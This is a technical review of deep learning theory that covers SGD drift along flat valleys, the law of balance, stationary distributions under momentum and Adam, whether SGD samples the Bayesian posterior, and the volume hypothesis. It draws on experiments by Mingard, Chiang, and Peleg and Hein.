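Noise can move a run steadily along a valley floor even though the loss there is constant. Consider $L=\tfrac12h(z)x^2$, whose minima form the line $x=0$ and whose curvature across the valley depends on $z$. Noise in $x$ keeps the average of $x^2$ at about $\eta s/(2h)$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $\tfrac12h'(z)x^2$, so the average change in $z$ per step is

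$$-\eta\cdot\frac{h'(z)}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta s}{2h(z)}=-\frac{\eta^2s\,h'(z)}{4h(z)}.$$

If the noise is proportional to the curvature, $s=ch$, the drift per step becomes $-\tfrac14\eta^2c\,h'(z)$, which moves the run towards the flatter part of the valley. The drift is proportional to $\eta^2$, so the run moves substantially only after about $1/\eta^2$ steps.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) derives how SGD moves along a smooth set of minima under general noise, in the limit of a small learning rate $\eta$ and over about $1/\eta^2$ steps. With label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the target at every step, the noise covariance on the set is proportional to the Hessian, and SGD follows a deterministic path that lowers the sum of the curvatures. With equal noise in all directions, SGD also moves randomly along the set. Ordinary minibatch training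 that fits all targets exactly has zero noise on the set, so every term in the equation is zero and the limiting motion stops.

The drift can remove an effect of initialization that gradient descent preserves. In the model of Woodworth and colleagues, gradient flow reaches the sparse solution only from very small starting weights. Li and colleagues proved that, with label noise and a small enough learning rate, SGD reaches that solution from almost any starting weights. The number of examples SGD needs grows no faster than the number gradient flow needs when it starts from very small weights.

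The table compares three kinds of motion for a valley with curvature about 1. The drift column uses $c=1$ and $h'(z)=1$, and the last column is for a ridge of height 2.

| Learning rate | Steps to settle within the valley, $1/(\eta h)$ | Steps to drift one unit along it, $4/\eta^2$ | Steps to cross the ridge, $e^{2/\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 400 | $5\times10^8$ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 40,000 | $7\times10^{86}$ |
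| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,000,000 | about $10^{869}$ |

The barrier heights in real networks are mostly unknown, so the last column shows only how steeply the crossing time depends on the learning rate. A run of a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would have time to settle and drift but almost no chance of crossing this ridge.

### The law of balance

In the product model, where the output is $uv$, gradient flow conserves $u^2-v^2$, but minibatch noise shrinks it. Let $g$ be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $uv$. One step changes $u$ to $u-\eta gv$ and $v$ to $v-\eta gu$. Squaring and subtracting gives

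$$u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)(u^2-v^2).$$

At the minimum, $g$ averages to zero, but $g^2$ has a positive average if the data are noisy. Each step then multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$ on average. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a variance of 1, the factor is 0.9999, so the difference falls by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps. From $(2,0)$, the difference would fall from 4 to about 0.03 in 50,000 noisy steps, and both weights would be close to 1, apart from fluctuations in the product. If the network can fit every example exactly, $g$ goes to zero and the difference stops shrinking early.

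Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, named this effect the law of balance and derived it in continuous time for any loss that stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a positive number and another is divided by it, as happens with the weights on either side of a ReLU unit. When the groups contain several weights, SGD balances their gradient noise, which makes their sizes only roughly equal. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units trained on noisy targets, the sizes of the two layers became close, but their gradient noise balanced much more precisely.

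Artificial Gaussian noise has the opposite effect. When Ziyin and colleagues added equal, independent noise to $u$ and $v$, as in Langevin dynamics, $u^2-v^2$ drifted without limit. They also point out that the order of limits matters. As the noise vanishes over a fixed number of steps, SGD approaches gradient descent, and $u^2-v^2$ keeps its initial value. But if the noise is fixed, however small, $u^2-v^2$ goes to zero as the number of steps grows. A stationary distribution for SGD can therefore be concentrated on balanced solutions even though $\mu_T$ still has nearly all its initial imbalance.

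### When the loss settles but the weights keep moving

Measurements on large networks show that the weights can keep moving after the training loss has levelled off. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off within each period, while the norm of the gradient over the full dataset stayed about the same. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 over 300 epochs, they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient still did not vanish. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved in the same way. On the smaller image dataset CIFAR-10, the gradient could go to zero.

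These experiments measured gradients, not how far the weights moved. A nonzero gradient at a fixed learning rate normally means that the weights are moving, but weight decay can cancel the gradient of the loss and leave them still. Movement also does not have to come from minibatch noise. In a two-weight example by Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent on the whole loss converged at a learning rate of 0.01 but jumped among a few points at 0.04.

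They explain the steady loss by arguing that the distribution of the weights converges to an approximately stationary one. Their proof uses a classical argument, averaging the distribution over the first $n$ steps. If every run takes one more step, only the first and last terms of this average change, so the probability of any event changes by at most $1/n$. This bound holds even if the runs are still drifting slowly, so the average being approximately stationary is weak evidence that $\mu_t$ itself has stopped changing.

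### Finite runs and falling learning rates

A stationary distribution can replace $\mu_T$ only if the learning rate is fixed and training runs long enough to remove the influence of the starting weights. Practical training recipes usually meet neither condition. The recursion for $V$ gives the following values for learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for 10,000 steps each, with noise variance equal to the curvature and starting weights of variance 1.

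| Curvature | Variance after training | Stationary variance at the final learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.144 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 1 | any value |

The steep direction ends at its stationary variance. In the direction with a curvature of 0.001, the final variance is nearly 300 times its stationary value. About three quarters of it comes from the initial weights, and most of the rest is noise from the first stage that later stages were too slow to remove. In the direction without curvature, the starting distribution is unchanged. The bulk that Belrose and Scherlis found suggests that real networks may have many directions that behave almost like this.

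Which valley a run ends in can depend on where it starts in the same way. Noise may carry runs across ridges while the learning rate is high, but crossings become exponentially rarer as the rate falls, so the final probabilities of the valleys depend on early training. Mandt and colleagues note that their assumptions often fail in that phase. If the learning rate tends to zero at a suitable speed, SGD converges to a set of critical points with probability one, but it is no longer ergodic and the limit depends on the initialization. Azizian and colleagues knew of no results that quantify the long-run distribution in that case.

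Stationary theory can therefore predict the local spread of $\mu_T$ well in steep directions, where training lasts many times $1/(\eta h)$ steps. It predicts the probabilities of separate valleys only if runs have had time to cross between them repeatedly.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum makes each step depend on previous ones, so the Markov chain has to include the velocity as well as the weights. Mandt and colleagues found that, for a quadratic valley and small steps, momentum with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the stationary covariance by $1/(1-\beta)$ and leaves its shape unchanged. At the common value of 0.9, the covariance is ten times larger, and the run approaches stationarity about ten times faster in directions of low curvature. So momentum acts much like a higher learning rate and does not correct the mismatch with the posterior.

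Adam also changes the shape. It uses momentum and divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Near a minimum the gradient is mostly noise, so Adam divides by roughly $\sqrt s$ and the effective learning rate is about $\eta/\sqrt s$. Substituting this into the small-step formula gives a variance of about $\eta\sqrt s/(2h)$. This rough calculation ignores momentum and assumes that each direction of curvature lines up with a single weight. The table again sets the noise variance equal to the curvature, with a learning rate of 0.01.

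| Division of the gradient | Variance at curvature 10 | Variance at curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SGD) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| By $\sqrt s$ (roughly Adam) | 0.0016 | 0.0050 |
| By $s$ | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |

Mandt and colleagues derived division by $s$ as the correction for sampling from the posterior. It makes the variances inversely proportional to curvature, as they are in the posterior. Adam falls between this correction and SGD.

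Adam also removes the influence of the initial weights faster than SGD in nearly flat directions. At a curvature of 0.001, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 100,000 steps to reduce the initial displacement by a factor of $e$, while by the same approximation Adam needs about 3,200. A weight that never receives a gradient still keeps its initial value.

The results on drift and balance do not carry over directly to momentum or Adam, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. In the product model, an idealized Adam without noise would move both weights by the same amount at each step and conserve $u-v$ instead of $u^2-v^2$. Starting from $(2,0)$, it would end near $(2.41,0.41)$, so changing the optimizer changes $\mu_T$ even without minibatch noise.

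## Whether training samples from the Bayesian posterior

Theorists want to use the posterior in place of $\mu_T$ because the posterior has a formula. Training samples from the posterior in the strong sense if the two distributions over weights are equal. They are equal in linear regression if all weights start with the same variance, but the three-weight loss and the product of two weights show that this fails in general. In the weaker sense, the two distributions only need to give functions approximately the same probabilities.

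Most of the direct evidence for the weaker claim comes from Mingard and colleagues. They compare two probabilities for each function $f$. With $S$ now standing for the training set,

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)=\Pr[\mathcal M(T(\theta_0,\omega))=f],\qquad P_B(f|S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

$P_{\text{OPT}}$ is the probability that an optimizer such as SGD ends at weights that compute $f$, given that the run fits the training set. $P_B$ is the posterior probability of $f$, which is zero if $f$ does not fit the training set. As before, $P(f)$ is the probability that an untrained network computes $f$, and $P(S)$ is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit the training set.

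Since $P(S)$ is the same for every function, one function that fits the training data has a higher posterior probability than another only if untrained networks compute it more often. If $P_{\text{OPT}}$ and $P_B$ agree, trained networks must generalize mostly because of the architecture and the initialization distribution rather than the optimizer.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with the labels reduced to even and odd. Mingard and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images, using SGD and a squared loss, and stopped each run at the first epoch of perfect training accuracy. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 other images, so about $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ functions fit the training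 set. They estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}$ from how often each string of labels appeared in a million runs.

They could not estimate the posterior by sampling random networks and keeping those that fit the training labels, because a random network almost never labels 10,000 images correctly. Instead, they used the infinite-width Gaussian process, conditioned on the training labels. They drew a million sets of outputs for the 100 test images from it and labeled each image by the sign of its output.

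The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. By comparison, a function chosen uniformly from those that fit the training set would misclassify about half the test images, and only about one such function in $10^{25}$ makes three errors or fewer.

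Results on other tasks were more mixed. The table shows how much of each distribution's probability belonged to functions that appeared in both samples. All four rows use a squared loss. The LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time, and Adadelta is a variant of SGD that, like Adam, adapts the step size for each weight.

| Task | Network and optimizer | Test examples | Optimizer's probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
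|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected, SGD | 100 | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomized | Fully connected, SGD | 50 | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, Adadelta | 50 | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar returns from the ionosphere | Fully connected, Adam | 50 | 99.8% | 43.1% |

Some of the missing overlap is due to small samples. The film-review row, for example, is based on 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior draws. The randomized labels had a larger effect on the results, with an average test error of 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Agreement also weakened with less training data. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, the functions found by posterior sampling accounted for only about 40% of the probability under Adagrad, another SGD variant.

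At the other extreme, a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing gave the same function more than 99% of the time under both methods. That agreement is a weak test because it concerns only one function.

With a cross-entropy loss, even the Gaussian process has no exact formula for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues approximated it with expectation propagation, which ranks functions reasonably well but underestimates their probabilities. To compensate, they multiplied the estimates by a constant for each task (3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar data and 115,000 for the film reviews). The cross-entropy results can therefore show that the two probabilities are correlated, but they are poor evidence that they are equal.

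Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel. Although that theory is about gradient descent, it matched SGD less well than the posterior did. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under SGD. They found this surprising and suggested that the theory's vanishingly small learning rate might be responsible.

### Differences between optimizers

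The results of training depend on the optimizer, but the posterior does not. The next table gives average test errors on the digit task with a cross-entropy loss. RMSprop is another variant of SGD with adaptive step sizes.

| Optimizer | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
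| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

The probabilities of individual functions show the same groupings. With batches of 128, Adam resembled Adagrad, and RMSprop resembled Adadelta. Adam with batches of 32 closely matched RMSprop with batches of 128. Whether larger batches raised or lowered the error depended on the loss, and with a squared loss they lowered it. Training with Adam for 64 more epochs after the network had fitted the data reduced the error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior.

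Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects. They separate the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from the question of how to make them generalize better. The choice of optimizer hardly matters for the first question, because an error of about 2% is far below the 50% expected from an arbitrary function that fits the data. It matters a great deal for the second, since the worst error in the table is 2.6 times the best.

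### Why the two distributions might agree

In the two-valley example, training and the posterior disagreed because the floors took up different fractions of their basins. Even with such differences, a large enough variation in $P_B$ would make $P_{\text{OPT}}$ and $P_B$ correlate. Let $r_f$ be the corresponding fraction for a function $f$, and suppose that gradient descent has no noise and every run succeeds. The basin of $f$ then has probability $P(f)/r_f$, and taking logarithms gives

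$$\log P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)=\log P_B(f|S)+\log P(S)-\log r_f.$$

The middle term is the same for every function, so only variation in $r_f$ can weaken the correlation. If $P_B$ varies by thirty orders of magnitude and $r_f$ by two, the correlation will be strong.

Mingard and colleagues make this argument informally, using the sizes of basins. The argument fits their results with randomized labels, where $P_B$ varied less and the correlation was weaker. But a million runs are enough to observe only functions with probabilities above about one in a million, and the argument guarantees much less over that narrower range. The close agreement among common functions is therefore an empirical finding that $r_f$ varies little between them.

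Another argument for agreement uses Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the Bayesian posterior that this algorithm samples in the long run under a squared loss. At temperature $\tau$ and with weight decay of strength $\gamma$, the posterior has a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau/\gamma$. This prior comes from the weight decay, because the starting weights no longer affect the distribution after a long enough run. It matches an initialization distribution of variance $\sigma^2$ only if $\gamma=\tau/\sigma^2$. Ordinary training doesn't add the Langevin noise and gives no reason to choose this value of $\gamma$.

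The difficulty remains even when the noise is very small. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity. In the two-valley example, Langevin dynamics confined to $[0,1]$ eventually crosses the ridge many times at any positive temperature. As the temperature then goes to zero, the stationary probability of valley A approaches 0.25, as in the posterior. If the temperature is zero from the start, no run crosses the ridge, and A has probability 0.8 however long training lasts.

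Mingard and colleagues also warn that arguments from stationary distributions may hold only after impractically long training. They prefer an analogy with evolution. In computer simulations, evolving RNA molecules tend to reach the folded shapes that random sequences produce most often, because those shapes turn up first. This argument does not require a steady state, so it suits networks whose training stops as soon as they fit the data.

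### The bias of random networks towards simple functions

The argument from basin sizes needs $P(f)$ to vary enormously between functions. Random networks do show such variation, and the functions they compute most often tend to be simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute it exactly, so researchers substitute the length of a compressed description, $K(f)$. Experiments on random ReLU networks agree with a bound of the form

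$$P(f)\lesssim2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory and limits only how probable complex functions can be. A uniform distribution would satisfy it too, so the existence of a bias is a separate, empirical fact about networks.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when this bias weakens. They used functions that take seven binary inputs and return one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}\approx3\times10^{38}$ such functions. Their networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 puts these networks in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions weakens.

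They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted those inputs perfectly, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with the larger starting weights made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both versions did poorly. A learner that chose uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

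The chaotic networks did worse even though their bias toward simple functions was still very strong. The simplest functions remained an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions dominate as a group unless the probability of each one falls at least as fast as $2^{-K}$. At a standard deviation of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and random networks produced functions of all complexities about equally often. If the bias were slightly weaker, so that the probability of each function fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability at complexity $K$ would grow as $2^{0.2K}$, making complexity 100 about 65,000 times as probable as complexity 20.

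This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the prior deliberately, and the results of training changed as they would if training sampled from the posterior. But large starting weights can also affect training directly by making it lazy, so the drop in accuracy may not all be due to the prior.

The preprint of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, also predicts quantitatively how complex the learned functions will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is about 0.0012 for an error of 10% and 64 examples. The prediction multiplies the prior probability of each level of complexity by the average of this probability over the five most accurate functions at that level. The predictions captured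 the main trends in SGD-trained networks across several targets and training-set sizes, but they concern only the overall complexity of the learned functions, and many different distributions over individual functions would be consistent with them.

The preprint also reports that networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 generalized worse with larger initial weights or more layers. Calculating posteriors for these tasks was not feasible, and the preprint does not rule out that SGD adds a useful bias of its own.

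The preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. Width did not affect complexity. ReLU networks computed simple functions almost regardless of depth and weight size, but with tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed most of the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, kept complexity low at any depth.

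Teney and colleagues also built a network that computes a weighted sum of sine waves and isn't biased toward low frequencies. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but Teney and colleagues found it practically useless because it has no bias toward any level of complexity. So gradient descent does not make every trainable architecture generalize. This result is compatible with the posterior account, but it doesn't show that gradient descent samples the posterior of a ReLU network.

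### Functions defined by only 100 labels

In the digit experiments, two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 test images, even if they disagree on every other input. Larger test sets were impractical because, according to Mingard and colleagues, doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. They repeated the comparison on a second set of 100 images and got similar results. They also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a long sequence of labels is approximately the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. They therefore suggest estimating probabilities for larger test sets by multiplying those from smaller ones.

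The near-independence also means that the hundreds of matching functions provide less evidence than hundreds of independent matches would. If errors are independent, the error rates on the 100 images determine the probabilities of all $2^{100}$ functions. A few hard images accounted for most of the errors, so if SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on those images, they will assign similar probabilities to hundreds of common functions.

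Small discrepancies also compound as the number of images grows. If the two probabilities of the most common function differ by a factor of 1.1 on 100 images, they would differ by a factor of $1.1^{100}\approx14{,}000$ on 100 independent groups of the same kind, or 10,000 images. The logarithms of the probabilities and the gap between them would both grow 100-fold, so the agreement would look as good as before on a logarithmic scale.

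A smaller experiment by Mingard and colleagues samples the exact posterior at finite width, without a Gaussian process. It uses functions of seven binary inputs, whose outputs can be listed in full. They drew ten billion random weight settings for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 units and kept those that fitted 32 training inputs. The probability that SGD found a given function was of a similar order of magnitude to the function's posterior probability. With a cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently found the most likely functions about twice as often as posterior sampling did. A factor of two is small on a logarithmic scale, but it can noticeably change the average error when one function dominates. The targets were also functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted the training data.

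### Feature learning

The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning. In the infinite-width limit it describes, conditioning on data changes the distribution of the output weights but not of the hidden weights. A network trained by SGD might develop a hidden unit that responds to cars, while the Gaussian process can approximate such a unit only by combining a huge number of random features. The two could perform similarly on easy tasks but generalize differently on harder ones.

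Defenders of the posterior account can reply that the Gaussian process is only a tool for estimating $P_B$, and that guess and check in a finite network can also produce features. If a network is so narrow that almost no random hidden layer allows a fit, the draws that fit must have unusual hidden weights. On this view, feature learning lets a small network express a function that would otherwise require a much wider one, but it doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

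The formula for the posterior supports the first part of the reply. Let $h$ be the hidden weights and $q(h)$ the probability that a random output layer fits the data with them. The posterior density of $h$ is its initial density multiplied by $q(h)/P(S)$, so the posterior shifts probability toward hidden weights that make a fit more likely. At infinite width, $q(h)$ is effectively the same for every draw, so the distribution of the hidden weights does not change. At finite width, $q(h)$ varies between draws, so the posterior differs from the result of freezing random hidden layers and resampling only the output layer, which does not weight the hidden layers by $q(h)$.

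The second part of the reply requires SGD to find the same features as the posterior, or at least features that generalize in the same way, which the formula does not show. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies in which Gaussian processes and SGD-trained networks had fairly similar accuracy on standard image datasets. But in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues, networks were much less accurate on CIFAR-10 when their features could not change, though poor optimization caused part of the drop. A direct test would compare SGD with the exact posterior of a finite network on a task where features matter, and the seven-input experiment is too simple to provide that test.

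### Sampling the posterior of larger networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate the posterior of finite networks too large for guess and check. It follows a long random walk through weight space, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues used this approach in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) and found that averaging predictions over the posterior gave worse results than a single network trained by SGD. Predictions improved when they used a "cold" posterior, whose density is the ordinary posterior density raised to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1, then normalized. Setting $T=0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

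The result contradicts Mingard and colleagues less than it seems to, because the posterior in their experiments is itself close to a cold one. It gives zero probability to any function that misclassifies a training example, a rule they describe as a low-temperature version of the cross-entropy loss. The match is not exact, because the cold posterior of Wenzel and colleagues also sharpens the prior.

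In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes long moves through weight space by simulating a particle that rolls over the loss surface. They computed each gradient on the whole dataset, which avoids minibatch noise but takes a great deal of computation. Averaging predictions over the ordinary posterior worked better than SGD, and a cold posterior brought little benefit. They attributed the larger benefit reported in earlier work mostly to data augmentation. However, the posterior averages generalized surprisingly poorly to corrupted or otherwise shifted inputs.

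A better or worse score for the posterior average would not settle whether training samples from the posterior. Averaging usually improves predictions even when all the networks come from the same distribution, so the fair comparison is with an average over many SGD-trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues also made this comparison, using deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained from different seeds. The ensembles' predictions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This is evidence against close agreement between training and the posterior, though the ensembles were limited in size and the prior in such studies is not necessarily the initialization distribution.

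The samplers may also be inaccurate. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees that they cover a neural network's whole posterior, so it tests them only on local properties, such as how quickly the low-loss volume near a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The samplers recovered useful local information, and a version of Langevin dynamics with adaptive step sizes did best. But a sampler can be accurate near one solution and still assign the wrong probabilities to separate regions, and a comparison with $\mu_T$ requires those probabilities.

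### Rare functions

Agreement on common functions is weak evidence of agreement on rare ones. In the digit experiment, functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws had 2.3% of the probability under SGD, whereas functions that never appeared in a million SGD runs had only 0.04% of the probability under the posterior. These percentages should be about equal if the two distributions were identical. SGD therefore gives more probability than the posterior does to functions that are rare under the posterior, even in the experiment where the two agreed best.

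Mingard and colleagues calculated $P_B$ for functions with any number of test errors and found that it fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. They could not measure $P_{\text{SGD}}$ for high-error functions, and they conjecture that it falls in the same way. Direct sampling cannot test this conjecture. If a function has posterior probability $10^{-20}$ but training produces it with probability $10^{-7}$, the posterior underestimates its probability under training by a factor of ten trillion, yet a million training runs have a 90% chance of never producing it.

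## Whether the volume of good solutions explains what training finds

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that generalize mainly because such networks fill most of the low-loss volume, which is the probability that $\mu_0$ gives to weights with low training loss. If so, guess and check should generalize about as well as gradient descent, but with a few dozen training examples, guess and check does much worse. The gap generally narrows as the number of examples grows, though researchers have measured it only in small networks. Theorems about a simplified model suggest that the gap also depends on width and depth.

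### Versions of the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines two claims. The volume claim is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well have much more probability under $\mu_0$ than those that don't. The sampling claim is that the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. Either claim can hold without the other. A strong bias in the optimizer could lead training to good solutions even if they had little volume, or away from them even if they had most of it.

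Scherlis and Belrose distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the sampling claim. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, but they think this is probably false for real networks. In their basin version, the total probability of each low-loss region must be proportional to its volume, but the distribution of runs within a region can differ from the posterior. The two-valley example violates even this, because valley A has a quarter of the low-loss volume but 80% of the runs end there. Their weakest version requires only that volume matter more than everything else when we compare two regions.

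Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis as only the claim that good solutions have a large volume. They doubt that this can be a fundamental explanation, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the network and training set. They prefer to start from the bias of random networks towards simple functions. If simple functions have most of the volume, then good solutions do too whenever the true pattern is simple.

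### Splitting the odds into volume and density

Let $A$ and $B$ be separate regions of weight space, both with low training loss. Networks in $A$ do well on new data, and networks in $B$ do badly. Write $f(\theta)$ for the density of $\mu_T$ relative to $\mu_0$, which is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability near $\theta$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu_0(A)$ gives

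$$\mu_T(A)=\int_A f\,d\mu_0=\mu_0(A)\cdot\bar f_A,\qquad \bar f_A=\frac{1}{\mu_0(A)}\int_A f\,d\mu_0.$$

Here $\bar f_A$ is the average of $f$ over $A$. Doing the same for $B$ and taking logarithms gives the decomposition of Scherlis and Belrose:

$$\log\frac{\mu_T(A)}{\mu_T(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B}.$$

They call the first term on the right the volume ratio and the second the density ratio. Before training, $f$ equals 1 everywhere, so the density ratio is zero. Everything the optimizer contributes later goes into the density ratio, including the effects of the learning rate, minibatch noise, stopping time and the shapes of the basins of attraction. For guess and check, $f$ has the same value at every solution, so the density ratio stays at zero.

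In the two-valley example, the floors of A and B have volumes of 0.02 and 0.06, and training ends on them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average density is therefore 40 on A's floor and 3.33 on B's. In base-10 logarithms,

$$0.602=-0.477+1.079.$$

Volume favours B by a factor of 3, density favours A by a factor of 12, and A ends up four times as likely.

The volume ratio can be enormous in high dimensions. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and region $A$ is 10% wider than $B$ in every direction. If $\mu_0$ is uniform, $A$ has $1.1^{1000}\approx10^{41}$ times the volume of $B$. An optimizer that favoured $B$ by a factor of a million would still end in $A$ almost every time.

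But the density ratio can be just as large. If $A$ and $B$ have equally large basins of attraction, gradient descent ends in each equally often. The density must then be about $10^{41}$ times higher in $B$, which cancels $A$'s volume advantage. So a large number of dimensions is not enough to make volume determine which solution training finds.

The decomposition holds exactly for any optimizer, provided that $\mu_T$ has a density relative to $\mu_0$. No such density exists if training moves weights outside the box of a uniform initialization, or if runs converge all the way to a lower-dimensional surface. The weakest version of the hypothesis is that, for suitable $A$ and $B$, the volume ratio is still larger than the density ratio at the end of training. Testing this directly would require measuring both ratios, but most experiments instead compare the average accuracy of trained networks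 with that of randomly sampled ones.

### Guess and check against SGD

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis after training networks without gradients. They repeatedly drew all of LeNet's weights uniformly between $-1$ and 1 until the network classified every training example correctly, a method called guess-and-check. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with as few as 16 training examples. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

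For ten classes and 100 to 1,000 examples, Chiang and colleagues switched to methods such as Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. These methods improve one starting point step by step. Their success is evidence that networks can generalize when trained without gradients, but it doesn't show that the chance of finding a solution is proportional to its volume.

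The comparison of SGD with guess and check depended on a normalized loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network can lower its cross-entropy loss without changing any label it assigns, so the raw loss is a poor way to compare networks that all fit the data. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each network's outputs by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Among networks with similar normalized loss, SGD and guess and check had similar average test accuracies.

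Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found two problems with this. The first is that the initial weights, drawn from $[-1,1]$, are large for this network and produce large outputs. Once the network gets every training example right, large outputs make the loss and its gradient tiny, so SGD practically stops. Guess and check avoids this problem because the scale of a layer does not affect the predicted labels.

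To measure the effect, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNet networks per method that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Starting or sampled weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 83.6% |
| SGD | Properly scaled, as in Kaiming initialization | 96.3% |

With proper scaling, SGD makes less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check. The experiment also shows how much the density ratio can matter, since rescaling the layers moves $\mu_T$ from networks with 16% error to networks with 4% error without changing the posterior over labels.

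The other problem is that the normalization makes networks of different widths hard to compare. It divides by the product of the matrix sizes, which is only a loose upper limit on how sensitively the output responds to the input, and the limit tends to become looser as the matrices grow. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they found on the training and test images. Among networks of similar loss, guess and check seemed to improve with width under the original normalization but got worse under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

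Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with at most 32 training examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. SGD improved as the networks became wider, while guess and check stayed about the same, as did the chance that a random network fits the data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Greater depth always made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

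SGD kept lowering the loss for 60 epochs, whereas guess and check accepted any network without training errors, so some of the gap might come from SGD's lower loss and not from a bias in which solutions it finds. Peleg and Hein addressed this by looking at SGD after a single epoch, when its normalized losses were similar to those of guess and check. At equal normalized loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate.

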